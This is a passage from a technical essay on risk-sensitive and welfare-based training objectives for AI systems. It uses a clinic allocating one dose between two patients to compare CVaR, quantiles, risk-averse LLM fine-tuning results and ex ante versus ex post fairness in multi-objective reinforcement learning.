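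CVaR violates independence. If it averages the worst half of cases, a sure reward of 4 scores 4 and an even chance of 3 or 10 scores 3. When each option is mixed half and half with a sure 0, the worst half of cases is all zeros in both mixtures, so both score 0. Independence requires the mixture containing the sure 4 to still rank higher. The median also violates independence here, since it is 4 against 3 before mixing and 0 for both afterward.

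CVaR over the worst 30% of cases gives Dev the same break-even chance between $y$ and the gamble as the entropic formula, 0.9, so one question about his attitude to risk couldn't tell the two formulas apart. But this CVaR ranks a policy that gives a useless answer 30% of the time equal to one that does so every time. Dev satisfies independence and prefers $z$ to $x$, so he would see a large difference between the two policies.

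Spectral measures can represent people who reject independence out of caution. In the common-ratio test, with dollars treated as rewards and the weights taken from the table, a sure \$3,000 scores 3,000 and an 80% chance of \$4,000 scores 2,800. Dividing both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, gives the smaller prize a score of 375 and the larger one 400, so the order switches, as it does for many people. An objective of this kind could therefore repair a real mismatch with raters, if the developer knew which weights described them.

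Stochastic dominance satisfies independence but not completeness. If one policy dominates another, it still does after both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. But in many pairs, like the one in the table, neither policy dominates the other. Developers who use dominance in training usually make it a requirement and maximize the mean among the policies that meet it. That combination can violate independence, because mixing two policies with a bad enough third can make both fail the requirement, even if only one failed it before.

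Unlike the other objectives, quantiles and dominance compare policies using only the order of the outcomes, so they work with any reward that ranks the outcomes correctly. This is an advantage because comparisons of sure outcomes establish that order more reliably than they establish how much better one outcome is than another. The advantage shrinks once training includes a KL penalty or trade-offs between prompts, because both depend on the size of those differences.

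Distributional reinforcement learning mainly changes what a system predicts. An ordinary method estimates the average total reward that will follow each action. A distributional method estimates the whole distribution of possible totals, for instance by predicting a set of quantiles. As Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues note, it then typically averages over that distribution and picks the action with the highest mean. Such a system could correctly predict that an action has a 1% chance of disaster and take it anyway. A developer can use the predictions to optimize CVaR or a quantile, but the predictions alone don't change the ranking of policies.

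### Why none of them can favor the coin toss

Suppose again that the clinic has one dose. Raters have compared only "Ana gets it" and "Ben gets it", and they are indifferent between the two. The proof has three steps.

1. Since the raters are indifferent, a reward that fits their preferences gives both outcomes the same score, $r$.
2. A policy that gives Ana the dose with probability $q$ earns $r$ with probability $q$ and $r$ with probability $1-q$. It therefore earns exactly $r$ on every run, whatever $q$ is.
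3. An objective that depends only on the distribution of rewards must give the same score to two policies with the same distribution. So "always Ana", "always Ben" and the coin toss all tie.

Mathematicians call objectives of this kind law-invariant. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for spectral measures, and the term also covers the mean, CVaR, quantiles and entropic utility. The three policies are also equally good under stochastic dominance. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the objective, so it applies to any law-invariant objective.

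The scores lose the necessary information before any averaging takes place, so the linearity used in the earlier proof is not the whole problem. These raters value a fair toss because heads and tails benefit different people, but once both outcomes are scored $r$, the scores don't show which person benefits. Bradley and Stefánsson's point about "thoroughly ex post" theories has the same basis.

When the fitted rewards differ slightly, a risk-averse objective ranks the toss lower than expected reward does. After the accidental 52–48 split, Ana's reward was 0.08 higher than Ben's, so expected reward ranked the toss between "always Ana" and "always Ben". CVaR over the worst half ties the toss with "always Ben" for last place, because the worst half of the toss's outcomes consists of the runs in which Ben wins.

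A developer could instead add a bonus for variance. The bonus would have to exceed 25 points per unit of variance to rank the toss above "always Ana" in this example. With a bonus that large, an even chance of a useless or an excellent medical answer would score far above always giving the excellent one. The bonus would also disappear if the raters' answers split exactly evenly, which is when the case for a toss is strongest.

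Risk aversion can look like a concern for fairness when it ranks a lottery higher for another reason. If the reward is the number of patients treated, CVaR over the worst half is 1 for the toss for one dose and 0 for the delivery that brings two doses or none, each with a 50% chance. The toss ranks higher because the number treated is certain. Each patient's chance of treatment doesn't affect the ranking, so "always Ana" also gets 1.

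A KL penalty can still break the tie, and some risk-averse methods put it inside the CVaR, which makes the result even more sensitive to the reference policy. When the reference policy favors Ana 80 to 20, a fair coin and "always Ana" tie under the usual penalized mean, at about $r - 0.22\beta$. With the penalty inside CVaR over the worst half, "always Ana" scores the same, but the coin scores about $r - 0.92\beta$ because its worst half is the runs that choose Ben, whom the reference policy seldom picks.

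Some widely used training already departs from the plain mean. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, rescales each prompt's rewards by their spread. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, give the objective this amounts to in an idealized case with pass-or-fail rewards. If $p(x)$ is the chance of passing on prompt $x$, GRPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p(x)}\,\big].$$

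An extra percentage point then counts about five times as much on a prompt with a 1% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate. The objective is a curved function of the policy's probabilities, so it can violate independence across prompts. But if treating Ana and treating Ben both count as a pass, the pass rate is 100% however the policy divides its choices, so a coin toss between them still scores the same as always treating Ana or always treating Ben.

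Representing these raters requires extra information. The record can include the draw and its odds, or the objective can separately track what each person stands to get.

### Training language models on their worst cases

The early work on language models aimed to prevent rare toxic outputs. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are tiny by current standards. The models had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone or online comments without toxicity. Training began with every example in the batch, so the model saw some successes, and then gradually narrowed to the lowest-scoring ones. They reported better results than ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative prompts.

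In one of their examples, the prompt came from a review that called a movie awful and its plot stupid, and it broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model wrote that the acting was fantastic. The classifier scored this much higher than the ordinary model's continuation, although the result makes little sense as a review.

Chaudhary and colleagues had to train a new model for each level of caution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so users can set the level when they run it. The objective is

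$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\big], \qquad G = \hat r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,\alpha)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

They trained the model at five levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. They ran the main experiments on a model with only 70 million parameters and repeated the work on models of up to 8 billion. The table gives average scores over the worst 20% and worst 80% of responses, where higher is better.

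| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On reviews, the cautious model did much better in the worst cases and about 0.10 worse over the broader range, though that loss could easily be noise because the standard deviations between training runs were about 0.25. On harmlessness, it did better on both measures. The adjustable model roughly matched models trained separately for each level of caution, and it needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a fixed model.

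The objective applies CVaR to each prompt's responses, counting only the worst of them, before it averages across prompts. This order matters for fairness. Of the two policies from the start, the first always answers the same half of prompts well and the other half badly, while the second has a 50% chance of answering any prompt well. If a good answer scores 1, a bad one scores 0, and we leave out the KL penalty, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the first policy scores 0.5, because half the prompts have no bad responses. The second scores 0, because the worst half of responses to every prompt is bad. The objective therefore ranks the policy that always fails the same users above the one that gives everyone a chance. If the developer pooled the responses to all prompts before taking the worst half, both policies would score 0.

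### Comparing whole distributions of harm

Safe RLHF instead separates harm from helpfulness. Developers train a reward model on judgments of which response is more helpful and a cost model on judgments of which is more harmful. They then maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe responses can offset very harmful ones.

Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, in a method they call Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Let $C_\pi$ be the cost of the trained policy's responses and $C_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference policy's. RAD requires

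$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_q(C_{\text{ref}}) - Q_q(C_\pi)\big)^+\,dq \;\geq\; \kappa,$$

so the trained policy must improve on the reference by a total of at least $\kappa$, adding up the quantiles at which its cost is lower. The weights $w$ let the developer emphasize the most harmful responses.

This condition is weaker than dominance because quantiles where the trained policy is worse count as zero. Suppose every response from the reference policy has a cost of 0, and the trained policy has a cost of −20 on 90% of responses and 100 on the other 10%. With all quantiles weighted equally, the trained policy scores 18, which clears the threshold of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, even though its worst responses are far more harmful than the reference policy's. They acknowledge that a positive score doesn't establish dominance. Their guarantee of lower risk applies when no quantile gets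 worse, which they say is typically close to true by the end of training.

They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs per version. The cost model classified 55% of responses as safe before this stage of training and 93% after Safe RLHF. The RAD versions ranged from 88% to 97%, and the best one put all its weight on the most harmful responses, as CVaR does. The version with equal weights reached 92%, no better than Safe RLHF, so the improvement came from emphasizing the worst cases, not from dominance alone.

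The CVaR version's worst responses were less harmful than those from Safe RLHF, but its responses were scored as more harmful on average, and the reward model rated them less helpful. Three other weightings improved safety while staying about as helpful as Safe RLHF. An AI judge also compared the CVaR version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that none of the models had trained on. It favored the CVaR version 29% of the time and Safe RLHF 25% of the time, and called the rest ties. Given how much the training runs varied, this is weak evidence that the CVaR version does better on new kinds of requests.

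### Risk in preference games

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, add caution to the preference games described earlier. They replace a response's average win rate against an opponent with a risk measure $\mathcal{R}$ of its win rates, such as CVaR or an entropic measure. For an opponent $\pi'$, and before any KL penalty, the policy's score is

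$$\sum_y \pi(y)\;\mathcal{R}_{y' \sim \pi'}\big[\Pr(y \succ y')\big].$$

The risk measure applies to the opponent's randomness, but the formula still averages over the policy's own. With the opponent fixed, each response has a fixed score, so the linearity proof applies here too. If all raters are indifferent between Ana and Ben, choosing Ana, choosing Ben and tossing a coin between them all get the same score, whichever risk measure is applied to the win rates.

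Horwitz and colleagues trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that covers both helpfulness and harm. A response won only if an AI judge preferred it and a cost model rated it safer. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best entropic version won 37% of the time, compared with 27% for the same method without a risk measure. It also did better on prompts where safety and helpfulness conflict (40% against 34%) and on the most severe safety prompts (61% against 57%).

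Horwitz and colleagues say the method has no "performance tax", since they found no statistically significant drop in how often the judge preferred its answers. That is encouraging, but the worst-case figures come from a sample of 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is about a dozen. The gains also depended on the setting, and a milder entropic version did slightly worse than the ordinary method on the most severe prompts. Training made the model cautious about which response an opponent might give, but the test measured its results on difficult prompts, and it isn't obvious why that caution should improve those results.

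### Who decides how cautious to be

In all of these experiments, the designer set the level of caution, and nobody asked raters which risks they would accept. Choosing $\alpha = 0.1$ doesn't make a model reflect raters' caution, just as choosing the mean doesn't make it reflect their risk neutrality. Liu and colleagues let a user adjust the level later, so it may reflect the user's attitude to risk rather than the raters'.

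Liu and colleagues say they don't know how users or designers should choose $\alpha$. In other fields, people who use CVaR choose $\alpha$ by following regulations or by trying several values to see how much the answer changes. Values from 0.01 to 0.1 are common in energy planning. Liu and colleagues also mention earlier work that estimated $\alpha$ from people's choices in a sequence of decisions, which would base the setting on a person's own behavior.

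A designer can also count the same caution twice. Suppose a developer has somehow learned Dev's utilities for gambles, rescaled to 0 for $x$, 2.7 for $y$ and 3 for $z$. Maximizing the mean utility already gives Dev's break-even chance of 0.9. If the developer uses CVaR over the worst half instead, the break-even chance rises to 0.95, and the model becomes more cautious than Dev wants.

Designers still have good reasons to add caution that raters didn't ask for. A company may be legally responsible for its model's worst answers, and the people harmed by a bad answer may not be the people who rated it. But designers have to defend these reasons as their own, because the reasons don't follow from the preference data.

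### The price of caution

Training on the worst cases uses data inefficiently. If $\alpha$ is 1%, a simple method generates 100 responses for every one it learns from. The problem gets worse as the model improves, because it produces fewer bad responses to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues train a second model to find low-scoring responses that the main model might still produce, then lower their probability directly (*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, 2025). On two small models, this gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very bad responses than ordinary training or a reward with an exponential penalty for low scores. The method takes about twice as much computation per update and requires building a model that is good at producing undesirable text.

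Risk-averse objectives also magnify errors in the learned reward. CVaR gives the worst outcomes up to $1/\alpha$ times their ordinary weight, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ an error in their scores can count ten times as much. Ni and Lai bound the performance lost during learning when an adversary flips some of the raters' answers. Moving from the mean to $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the part of their bound due to flipped answers ten times larger and the part due to ordinary noise about three times larger.

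A CVaR objective depends most on the scores of terrible responses, which are also among the hardest to estimate. If raters reject one response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, their fitted scores are 4.6 and 6.9 points below the alternative's. Telling those rejection rates apart takes thousands of comparisons.

Caution also complicates planning for systems that act over many steps. Suppose a run has an even chance of starting well or badly. If it starts well, the total reward will be 10. If it starts badly, the system can take a sure 2 or an even chance of 0 or 6. If the system plans at the outset by maximizing CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, it will plan to gamble after a bad start, because the bad starts make up that whole half and the gamble averages 3 there, compared with 2 for the sure option. But if it applies the same rule again after a bad start, the sure option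 scores 2 and the gamble scores 0, so it abandons the plan.

Ni and Lai avoid this with a standard technique in which the system tracks a threshold along with its current situation. The threshold starts at the edge of the worst cases and falls by each reward earned. The system then chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. With a threshold of 6 in the example, the sure option falls short by 4 and the gamble by 3 on average, so the system gambles as planned. It behaves like the resolute clinic that honors its toss, but it has no more reason than before to hold a toss. Ni and Lai also show that, once the threshold is fixed, choosing actions at random can't improve the result.

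Entropic utility doesn't need a threshold. Because $e^{-k(r_1 + r_2)} = e^{-kr_1}e^{-kr_2}$, rewards already earned multiply the value of every remaining option by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. Quantiles are harder because the system has to keep track of which quantile to aim for as events unfold. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also prove that calculating an exact quantile is PP-hard (PP is a class of problems that includes all of NP), even with only two states and no choices to make. They make learning more stable by averaging the quantiles just below the target, but calculating that average exactly is just as hard.

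This planning difficulty affects an agent that earns rewards over many steps, such as one that books appointments or moves supplies. It doesn't arise for a chatbot that gets one reward for a finished response, since the chatbot earns nothing along the way and its threshold never changes.

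## Objectives that score each person's chances

Risk-sensitive objectives can't rank a coin toss between Ana and Ben above both outright choices, because a single reward doesn't show who benefits. A developer can keep that information by recording a separate return for each patient. Let $G_A$ be 1 if Ana gets the dose and 0 if she doesn't, and define $G_B$ the same way for Ben. A welfare function $W$ then combines the two returns into one score. Whether the toss can score highest depends on whether the developer averages over runs before or after combining the returns.

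### Two orders of averaging

The two options are

$$W\big(\mathbb{E}[G_A],\,\mathbb{E}[G_B]\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[W(G_A,G_B)\big].$$

The first objective is the welfare of expected returns. Ana's expected return is her chance of getting the dose, so this objective evaluates a policy ex ante. The second is the expected welfare of returns. It scores the result of each run and then averages the scores, so it evaluates a policy ex post. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the first the scalarization of the expected return and the second the expectation of the scalarized return. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that both lead to the same policies if $W$ is a weighted sum.

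They differ when $W$ is curved. A common choice of $W$ is Nash social welfare, which for two people is the square root of the product of their returns, $\sqrt{G_A G_B}$.

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Always Ana | 0 | 0 |
| 80–20 lottery | 0.4 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 |

If Ana's chance is $q$ and Ben gets the dose otherwise, the first objective equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is highest at $q = 1/2$. The second objective is always 0, because one patient gets no dose in every run.

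Under the second objective, a mixture can't beat both of its parts, whatever the welfare function, because $W(G_A,G_B)$ is a fixed number for each outcome and its average is an ordinary expected reward. The first objective doesn't have this limit if $W$ is concave, meaning that a blend of two sets of returns never scores less than the same blend of their scores. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that random policies can then be fairer than any deterministic one.

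Nash welfare also has a flaw, because letting the dose expire unused scores 0, the same as giving it to Ana outright. The generalized Gini function avoids this tie by taking a weighted sum with the larger weight on whoever is worse off. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the welfare of expected returns is 0 for wasting the dose, 0.3 for treating either patient outright and 0.5 for the toss.

### How the ranking violates independence

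Under Nash welfare of expected returns, the toss scores 0.5 and "always Ana" scores 0. Mixing each of these policies half and half with "always Ben" reverses their order, which violates the independence axiom. The mixture with the toss gives Ana a 1/4 chance and Ben a 3/4 chance, and scores about 0.43. The mixture with "always Ana" gives each person an even chance, and scores 0.5.

Someone who values fair chances would want this reversal. If Ben already gets the dose in half of all cases, giving it to Ana in the other half makes their chances equal, while tossing a coin in the other half leaves her with only a one-in-four chance.

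An objective of this kind can also represent Elif, the rater who cares about the size of each patient's chance. If one of the two always gets the dose,

$$\mathbb{E}[G_A] + \mathbb{E}[G_B] + 4k\,\mathbb{E}[G_A]\,\mathbb{E}[G_B]$$

equals the value she places on the policy, $1 + 4k\,q(1-q)$. The developer still has to learn $k$ from somewhere.

### Fair on average, unfair every time

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose expected welfare over the welfare of expected returns because they don't want to call a policy fair if every run is unfair and only the average is even. In their example, one policy gives returns of $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ with equal probability, and another always gives $(0.5-\epsilon,\,0.5-\epsilon)$. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, the welfare of expected returns is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.49 for the second,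 so the first ranks higher. Expected welfare is 0 for the first and 0.49 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

This is a strong objection when people can share the good. Most people who like fair lotteries would still rather split a cake than toss a coin for it, even if cutting it loses a few crumbs. The welfare of expected returns treats a 50% chance of the cake as equal to half the cake, so it ranks the coin toss above a split that loses crumbs. But nobody can split the clinic's dose, so expected Nash welfare scores every allocation 0 and gives no guidance.

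In *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study the same conflict in choosing where to put a public facility. Suppose two people live 2 kilometers apart. If the planner builds at one of their homes, chosen at random, each person's expected distance is 1 kilometer. If the planner builds halfway between them, each person's distance is 1 kilometer for certain. The largest expected distance (the ex ante measure) is 1 kilometer either way, but the expected largest distance (the ex post measure) is 2 kilometers under the random choice and 1 at the midpoint. They propose the ex ante measure as a complement to the ex post one, partly because their theory already assumes that people judge a procedure by their own expected distance.

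A developer could combine the two objectives. With equal weights, the combined objective scores the gamble in Fan and colleagues' example at 0.25 and the near-even split at 0.49. With one indivisible dose, it scores the toss at 0.25 and giving the dose outright to one person at 0. These rankings match what many people seem to want, which is to share the good if possible and the chances if not.

The usual advice in reinforcement learning doesn't settle the matter, because its reasoning is about results. According to *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024), the advice is to use the welfare of expected returns when a policy will run many times and its returns add up, and expected welfare otherwise. If the clinic tosses a coin for one dose, the Nash welfare of the actual result is 0. If it tosses separately for each of ten doses, the expected Nash welfare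 of the two patients' average results is about 0.47, close to the ex ante score of 0.5. More generally, a policy's score under such objectives can depend on the number of runs used to judge it, according to *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025).

The 2014 survey applies this advice to medicine, where each patient goes through treatment once and so should care about expected welfare. This is convincing if the returns measure different parts of one patient's health, since a good chance of relief does little for someone who gets only the side effects. It is less convincing if each return belongs to a different patient, because Ana may reasonably want a chance at the dose even though a single toss can't produce an equal result.

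Public institutions use both standards. Manski (2025) observes in *What is the general Welfare?* that democratic societies usually treat equals equally ex post, for instance by charging the same tax to people with identical incomes and deductions. But Americans also accept random tax audits, random calls for jury service and the Green Card lottery, which treat people equally only ex ante.

### Steering a trained policy toward fairness

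Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite view from Fan and colleagues. They say that expected welfare can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, so developers must optimize the welfare of expected returns. The argument is incomplete, because nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ but doesn't show which is fair.

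Their method starts with a policy that someone has already trained on total reward, and leaves it unchanged. A second network, called QFair, learns to estimate how much each action will add to welfare, given the returns $R$ that each person has received so far. When the system runs, it tilts the original policy toward actions with higher estimates:

$$\pi'(a \mid s, R) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,R,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

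This is the same kind of tilt as in the best policy under a KL penalty. It never adds an action that the original policy never takes, so if the original policy always chose Ana, Ben would still have no chance.

QFair's training reward for each step is the welfare that the step adds, $W(R + r) - W(R)$. These differences add up to the welfare of the final returns, so QFair maximizes the expected welfare of returns, the objective its designers argue against. Siddique and colleagues state that this is equivalent to maximizing the welfare of expected returns, but that holds only if a policy produces the same returns on every run. In the clinic, with Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, treating either patient adds 0.3, so QFair would leave an 80–20 policy unchanged.

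They tested it in three simulated environments, including a 10-by-10 grid where an agent harvests four crops and a maze of four rooms where it collects three resources. The table gives results for PPO, a common training algorithm. "Gini-trained" means the developers trained the policy on welfare from the start. The last column shows inequality between the returns.

| Environment and policy | Total return | Lowest single return | Highest single return | Inequality |
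|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 | 1.00 |
| Crops, with QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 724 | 0.88 |
| Crops, Gini-trained | 483 | 52 | 203 | 0.28 |
| Four rooms, original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 | 0.87 |
| Four rooms, with QFair | 296 | 0.22 | 208 | 0.64 |
| Four rooms, Gini-trained | 280 | 57 | 146 | 0.29 |

QFair reduced inequality without lowering the total, which is useful for a method that doesn't retrain the policy, but it barely helped the most neglected crop or resource. Training on welfare from the start helped much more, though it lowered the total a lot in the crop environment and slightly in the maze. It also wasn't reliable, since the Gini-trained policy still neglected at least one crop almost completely when trained with another algorithm, A2C.

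In the third environment, which simulates sea otters and the abalone they eat, the QFair versions had the lowest inequality and protected the rarer species best. To measure welfare, Siddique and colleagues averaged the returns over 100 runs and then applied the Gini function, so they judged policies by the ex ante standard. The experiments measure balance between the returns to crops, resources and species, but don't test whether a policy would share the chances of one indivisible good.

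### Training with a reward that changes

To favor the toss, the developer has to optimize the welfare of expected returns itself. No fixed reward for single trajectories can express this objective, but a sequence of rewards can. Write $J_i$ for person $i$'s expected return and $\theta$ for the policy's adjustable parameters. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, W(J_1,\dots,J_n) = \sum_i \frac{\partial W}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla_\theta J_i.$$

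Each update is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning step on a weighted sum of the individual returns, where each person's weight is the current slope of the welfare function with respect to their expected return. The developer estimates everyone's expected return, calculates these slopes, updates the policy and repeats.

Suppose the policy gives Ana an 80% chance. Under Nash welfare, the slopes are

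$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial J_A} = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{0.8}} = 0.25, \qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial J_B} = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{0.8}{0.2}} = 1.$$

For this update, treating Ben earns four times as much reward as treating Ana, so his chance rises. At 50–50, both slopes are 0.5 and his chance stops rising. If an update overshoots to 30–70, Ana's slope is about 0.76 and Ben's is 0.33, which moves the policy back toward 50–50.

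The welfare function can largely offset an unfair reference policy. With an 80–20 reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximizes Nash welfare minus the KL penalty gives Ana about a 56% chance, compared with 80% under expected learned reward.

The updates need to be small. If the developer fixed the weights at 0.25 and 1 and trained to the end, the policy would always choose Ben. Recalculating the weights and training to the end again would make it always choose Ana. Fan and colleagues describe the same problem at a delivery company, where engineers raise the reward for deliveries to neglected places and the system starts neglecting others. Fixing the weights at their ideal values doesn't work either, because the slopes are then equal and every split between Ana and Ben scores the same.

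A developer can also let the policy swing back and forth during training and keep all the versions as a mixture. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, describe this kind of training as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the rewards. The guarantee in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) likewise applies to a mixture of policies. If half the versions always choose Ana and half always choose Ben, the clinic must draw a version at random for each dose, because installing only the last version could give one patient every dose.

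Estimating the slopes takes many runs. If a fair policy happens to treat Ana six times in ten, the estimated slopes are about 0.41 for her and 0.61 for Ben, when both should be 0.5. These errors don't fully cancel, because the slope is a curved function of the estimated returns, so the estimate is biased. Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, proved that a method with this bias still gets close to the best policy, but halving the remaining gap takes about 16 times as many runs. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls the bias and reduces that factor to about 4.

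### Objectives over visit frequencies

These methods belong to a wider field called convex or general-utility reinforcement learning. Its basic quantity is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each situation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\lambda_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\; a_t = a),$$

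where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later steps. Ordinary expected reward multiplies each frequency by a fixed number and adds up the results. General-utility methods allow other functions of the frequencies. Each person's expected return is a weighted sum of frequencies, so a concave welfare function of expected returns is also a concave function of the frequencies.

This helps with optimization. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex set, so maximizing a concave function over them is a well-behaved problem, even though small changes to a policy can affect the objective in complicated ways. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this hidden convexity. The same framework covers imitating an expert, exploring as widely as possible and meeting constraints. Zahavy and colleagues prove that goals of this kind can't in general be replaced by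 a fixed reward for each situation and action.

Expected welfare is harder to optimize than the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy that comes close to maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, even in a deterministic environment. Their proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible items between people into a reinforcement learning problem. By contrast, developers can efficiently compute the best randomized policy for the Nash welfare of expected returns.

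### How much equality to ask for

The welfare function matters most when the patients don't benefit equally. *FairDICE* (2025) uses a family of functions in which one number, $\alpha$, sets the balance between total return and equality. Suppose the dose would do Ben only 60% as much good as it would do Ana. If Ana's chance of getting it is $q$, the expected benefits are $q$ for her and $0.6(1-q)$ for him.

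| $\alpha$ | What the objective maximizes | Ana's chance under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum of expected benefits | 100% |
| 1/2 | Sum of their square roots | 62.5% |
| 1 | Nash welfare | 50% |
| Approaching infinity | The smaller expected benefit | 37.5% |

Only Nash welfare gives equal chances here. The last objective equalizes expected benefits, so it gives the better chance to the patient who would benefit less. Someone who wants "fairness" could mean equal chances or equal expected benefits, so a developer can't choose $\alpha$ from that word alone.

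A developer can instead set a minimum chance for each person. Suppose treating Ana is worth 1, treating Ben is worth 0.95, and each patient must have at least a 40% chance of treatment. The best policy then gives Ana a 60% chance and Ben a 40% chance. A fixed bonus of 0.05 for treating Ben would only make every split score the same.

Such minimums also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a system that moves left or right twice. The system maximizes one expected reward while keeping a second from being negative. Any policy that meets this condition ranks above any that doesn't. The following payoffs illustrate their argument.

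| Moves | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 3 | −1 |
| Right, left | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |

An even lottery between "right, left" and "right, right" ranks above the sure outcome "left, left", because the lottery meets the condition, with an average second reward of 1, and "left, left" doesn't. Mixing each option half and half with "right, right" reverses the ranking. The lottery's main reward falls to 0.25, while the "left, left" mixture has a main reward of 1.5 and meets the condition with a second reward of exactly 0. The added "right, right" runs offset the violation, which they couldn't do if the objective scored each run separately.

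Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their account of goals. Whether that counts against a clinic's constraint depends on the reason for the constraint. If the second reward measured deaths from a drug, safe runs would offset dangerous ones, and a regulator might well object. If it measured Ben's chance of treatment, the offsetting would be intended, because the runs that treat Ben make it acceptable to treat Ana in the others.

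### Whose chances count

All of these objectives require a list of people and a return for each of them. The clinic's form lists two names, but the developer can't tell from a learned reward of 1.4 how much of it belongs to Ana. The developer must record who received what or train a separate reward for each person. Siddique and colleagues assume that the system can observe the separate returns while it runs.

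The people affected by a chatbot's answer are harder to list. If a user asks how to get an earlier surgery date, the answer may make someone else wait longer. Including more people also slows learning. Fan and colleagues' method took longer to converge as the number of separate returns grew.

Scoring groups instead of individuals shortens the list of scores but can hide unfairness within each group. In a simulated lending experiment in *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues scored a bank by the difference in the number of loans it gave to two groups. A bank could score perfectly while lending only to the same few people in each group. Manski similarly points out that equality of opportunity between groups is compatible with any amount of inequality within them.

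Fan and colleagues note that multiplying one person's returns by a constant doesn't change which policy is best under Nash welfare. Adding a constant can change it, though. If the developer adds 10 to both patients' returns, the toss scores 10.5 and an outright gift about 10.49, so a small difference in benefit could outweigh fairness. A developer who uses Bradley–Terry rewards must therefore first decide what counts as receiving nothing.

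### Which decisions to count together

Alamdari and colleagues give an example with two countries and 80,000 vaccine doses. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to the first country for two months and then does the same for the second. Another sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first plan, the second country waits two months for any. They therefore distinguish between judging fairness at the end of a process, at regular intervals, at every step, and at chosen points, such as after every million doses.

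The same choice arises for chances. Suppose the clinic gets one dose a month for a year, and Ana and Ben could each use every dose. The table lists Nash welfare scores for three policies. The last column is the sum of the monthly scores, each based on the chances as they stand at the start of that month.

| Policy | Chances over the year | Results over the year | Chances each month |
|---|---|---|---|
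| Toss once, and the winner gets all 12 doses | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss every month | 6 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Take turns | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Over the year, all three give each patient an expected six doses, so they have the same welfare of expected returns. Judging the year's results favors taking turns, while judging each month's chances favors monthly tosses. Most people would probably find taking turns fair and a single toss for the whole year harsh. When decisions repeat, a developer therefore has good reason to give results some weight and to save lotteries for goods that people can't share over time.

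Averaging over many forms can also hide unfairness. A policy that always picks the first name gets the same score as a coin toss if each name comes first equally often, but it gets 0 if the developer scores chances separately for each form.

### Remembering that a draw took place

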